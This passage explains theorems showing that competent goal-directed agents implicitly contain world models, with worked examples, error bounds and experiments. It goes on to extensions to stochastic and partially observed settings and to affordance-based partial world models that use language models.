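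Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to changed dynamics requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a lamp and a motor on a machine always switch on together. An agent can plan well with a model that predicts both at once. If an engineer disconnects the lamp, the agent needs to know whether the lamp controlled the motor or the motor controlled the lamp. It can't tell from the old transition probabilities, which are the same in both cases.

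### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that chooses actions to achieve a given goal. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and its *depth* is the number of goals in it. A goal can also consist of several alternative sequences, of which the agent needs to achieve only one.

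The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its dynamics never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance.

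The proof uses a procedure for questioning the agent. Suppose a robot wants to open a gate by pulling a lever, and the gate opens on 30 per cent of pulls. An observer who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a green button and then see the gate open *at most* $k$ times in 25 pulls, or press a red button and then see the gate open *more than* $k$ times. Since the robot can't change how often the pulls work, its only decision is which button to press.

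| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 81% | red |
| 6 | 34% | 66% | red |
| 7 | 51% | 49% | green |
| 8 | 68% | 32% | green |

The observer raises $k$ one step at a time and notes where the robot switches from red to green. A perfect robot switches at 7, which gives an estimate of 7/25, or 0.28. If the robot may fall short of the best chance by up to a fifth ($\delta = 0.2$), it could also choose red at $k = 7$, where the two options are nearly equal, and switch at 8. The estimate would then be 0.32. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome estimates the whole transition function.

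Each pull adds two simple goals, pulling the lever and getting the required outcome, and the first button press adds one more. A test with 25 pulls therefore has depth 51. For a transition with true probability $P$, the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With no failures ($\delta = 0$) and depth 51, a probability of 0.5 gives $\sqrt{0.5/50} = 0.1$. A probability of 0.01 gives $\sqrt{0.0198/50}$, or about 0.02.

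| Goal depth | Largest error, probability 0.5 | Largest error, probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

An error of 0.02 is small in absolute terms, but it is twice the probability of a 1 per cent event. At depth 51, even a perfect agent's choices can't distinguish such an event from an impossible one. The event fails to occur in 25 tries 78 per cent of the time, so the agent bets on "at most 0" and the observer estimates the probability as zero. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons or imperfect performance can leave out rare transitions. Hitting a rare patch of oil on a race track is one such transition, so competence at many goals does not rule out a dangerous gap in the agent's model.

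### What the theorem covers in practice

Giving an agent the either-or goals is close to asking it for the probability outright. An agent that reliably chooses between "at most 7" and "more than 7" must have something equivalent to an estimate of 7 in 25. It is more surprising that the theorem holds for any training method and any kind of network. But a household robot could follow thousands of ordinary instructions without being good at these particular goals, and the theorem would then give no guarantee about it.

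Richens and colleagues point out that the proof requires the agent to be competent at only a small set of such goals. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 possible transitions. With 25 pulls, and with each question halving the range of $k$, an observer would need about five questions per transition, or about 10,000 in all.

They tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment of this size, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

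| Depth setting used in the questions | Agents with 500 steps | Agents with 3,000 steps | Agents with 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.059 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.058 | 0.031 |

More experience improved the recovered model much more than deeper questions did. The limit of 0.031 is about what the agents' own data would allow, since 10,000 steps give about 100 trials of each state-action pair, enough to estimate a probability of 0.2 with an average error of about 0.03.

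All of these agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption. The models recovered from their choices alone were still fairly accurate on average, which suggests that the method tolerates imperfect agents. The experiment does not show that agents without an explicit model end up with one, because every agent in it planned with a model it had learned from its random steps.

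Richens and colleagues also showed that agents with only one-step goals need no such model. Suppose two switches can light a lamp and the agent only has to light it at the next step. If both switches work equally often, either choice is optimal, whether they work 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent, so the agent's choice reveals nothing about the probabilities. When the switches differ, its choice shows only which one is better.

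Neither result applies to observational dropout. The cart-pole agent has to plan over many steps, but it has only one goal, so the theorem doesn't imply that its policy encodes an accurate model. Its environment is also only partly observable.

### Randomness, hidden states and simpler questions

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first extension covers agents that choose partly at random. It requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent that picks between the two alternatives by coin toss always gets at least half the best achievable chance, and nothing can be learned from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker. For a perfect agent, depth 51 and a probability of 0.5, the largest error is about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

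The second extension covers environments that the agent sees only in part, and it holds even if every state looks the same. The goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can meet them without ever finding out that it has. In a finite environment where every state can lead to every other, an agent that moves at random will eventually return to the lever as often as it needs to. It only has to choose the right button at the start, and for that it needs the probability.

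Cifuentes notes that the result changes if the goals refer to what the agent observes. If all states look alike, an agent can achieve such goals perfectly without knowing the dynamics. A penalty for taking too long might also undermine the proof, because wandering at random would no longer be good enough. Observation-based goals and time penalties are both common in practice, which limits what the extension implies about agents such as those in the 2019 experiments.

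Cifuentes also simplified the questions. Each alternative in the original questions combines a huge number of possible sequences, while the new questions compare just two sequences, such as "one success" and "$m$ failures in a row". Suppose a lever works with probability 0.1. The chance of $m$ failures in a row is 0.109 at $m = 21$ and 0.098 at $m = 22$, so a perfect agent chooses the failures at $m = 21$ and the success at $m = 22$. From this switch alone, we can infer that the lever's success probability is between about 0.099 and 0.103. With the original questions at a similar depth, the guaranteed error would be about 0.06. In general, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log n / n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

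### Modelling only the actions that work

A model can also be partial by covering only some actions. An *affordance* is an action that a situation makes possible for a particular agent. For example, a robot hand can pick up a block next to it but not one across the room. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, study models that predict only the results of afforded actions.

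Some skills are basic, while others are tied to particular tasks. Picking up an uncovered block works whether the job is to build a tower or to clear the table, but putting the red block on the blue one is useful only for some jobs. A model of the basic skills should therefore carry over to many tasks.

Their first theorem adapts the result of Richens and colleagues. If an agent is competent at long tasks made up of afforded actions, its policy encodes an accurate model of those actions, but the theorem guarantees nothing about other actions. A competent agent may occasionally fail a task completely, provided its failures are independent. If it otherwise performs perfectly, the typical error at depth $n$ is $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 0.05 at depth 100. The chance of an error above 0.1 is at most about 0.04 per cent if the agent fails at 1 per cent of tasks, and at most 19 per cent if it fails at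 10 per cent.

The second theorem concerns search. Suppose a robot has 20 actions, only three of which make sense, and a task requires one particular sequence of five. Random search takes $20^5$, or 3.2 million, attempts on average with all 20 actions and $3^5$, or 243, with only the three. But if the right sequence includes an action outside the three, the restricted search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore let the search try other actions occasionally. If one of the five steps requires an excluded action and the search spends a fifth of its choices on excluded actions, it takes about 17,000 attempts on average. They also give a method for when the best share isn't known in advance. For sequences of this length, it takes at most about 35 times as many attempts as a search using the best share.

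One experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. A language model predicted the result of each action, and the search could run only four simulated attempts before the robot acted. The full model covered every action. For the partial model, a language model first listed the afforded actions, using rules such as "a block can move only if nothing is on top of it."

| Three blocks | Search score | Simulations needed | Language-model calls | Steps to finish |
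|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.0 | more than 4 | 40 | more than 10 |
| Partial model | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Partial model, affordances from a program | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

The full model never found a reward within the budget. With five blocks, the partial model also led to better results when the robot acted, averaging 1.56 against the full model's 0.79. With seven blocks, the averages were 0.21 for the partial model and −0.84 for the full model, but the partial model's results varied by 0.62 between runs. Each average covers only four runs.

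The same language model made the predictions in both cases, so the gain came from searching fewer actions, not from learning less about the world. Searching fewer actions didn't reduce the number of language-model calls, since listing the affordances takes calls too. Wrong affordances can make the search fail badly even with a perfect model. This happened when Khetarpal and colleagues used the simulator itself as the model and introduced mistakes into the list of afforded actions.

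### The range of goals determines how much to model

Alver and Precup's agents transferred better because they ignored the moving balls, while Richens and colleagues showed that a sufficiently general agent can't ignore much. The two results are compatible because they concern different ranges of goals. Every task in the two-room experiment ended at the green square, so the balls never mattered. If the agent also had to touch a blue ball on request, it would need to know where the balls were and how they moved, which its simplified features leave out. The goals used by Richens and colleagues can refer to any transition, so each transition matters for at least one goal. Adding goals is like adding policies or functions in the theory of value equivalence, where each addition can only shrink the set of acceptable models.

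Similar tasks can still share a small model. The robot arm's basic skills suit many block-moving jobs, and a model of the upright pole suits many starting angles. A designer who knows the range of future tasks can therefore decide what to leave out. Without that knowledge, the designer risks leaving out something a later task needs.

Researchers could use observational dropout to measure how much more the model learns as the range of goals grows. In the grid world, they could reward the agent for reaching a corner and tell the policy which corner to reach. An agent that always starts in the middle and heads for the bottom right corner needs to predict only moves down and to the right. Adding the other three corners one at a time should make the missing directions appear in the model, provided that the peek probability is low enough for the policy to depend on the model's predictions. The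 convolutional model is large enough to represent all four directions, so if some were still missing with all four corners in use, the likely cause would be the optimiser or a policy that waits for real observations before moving in those directions.
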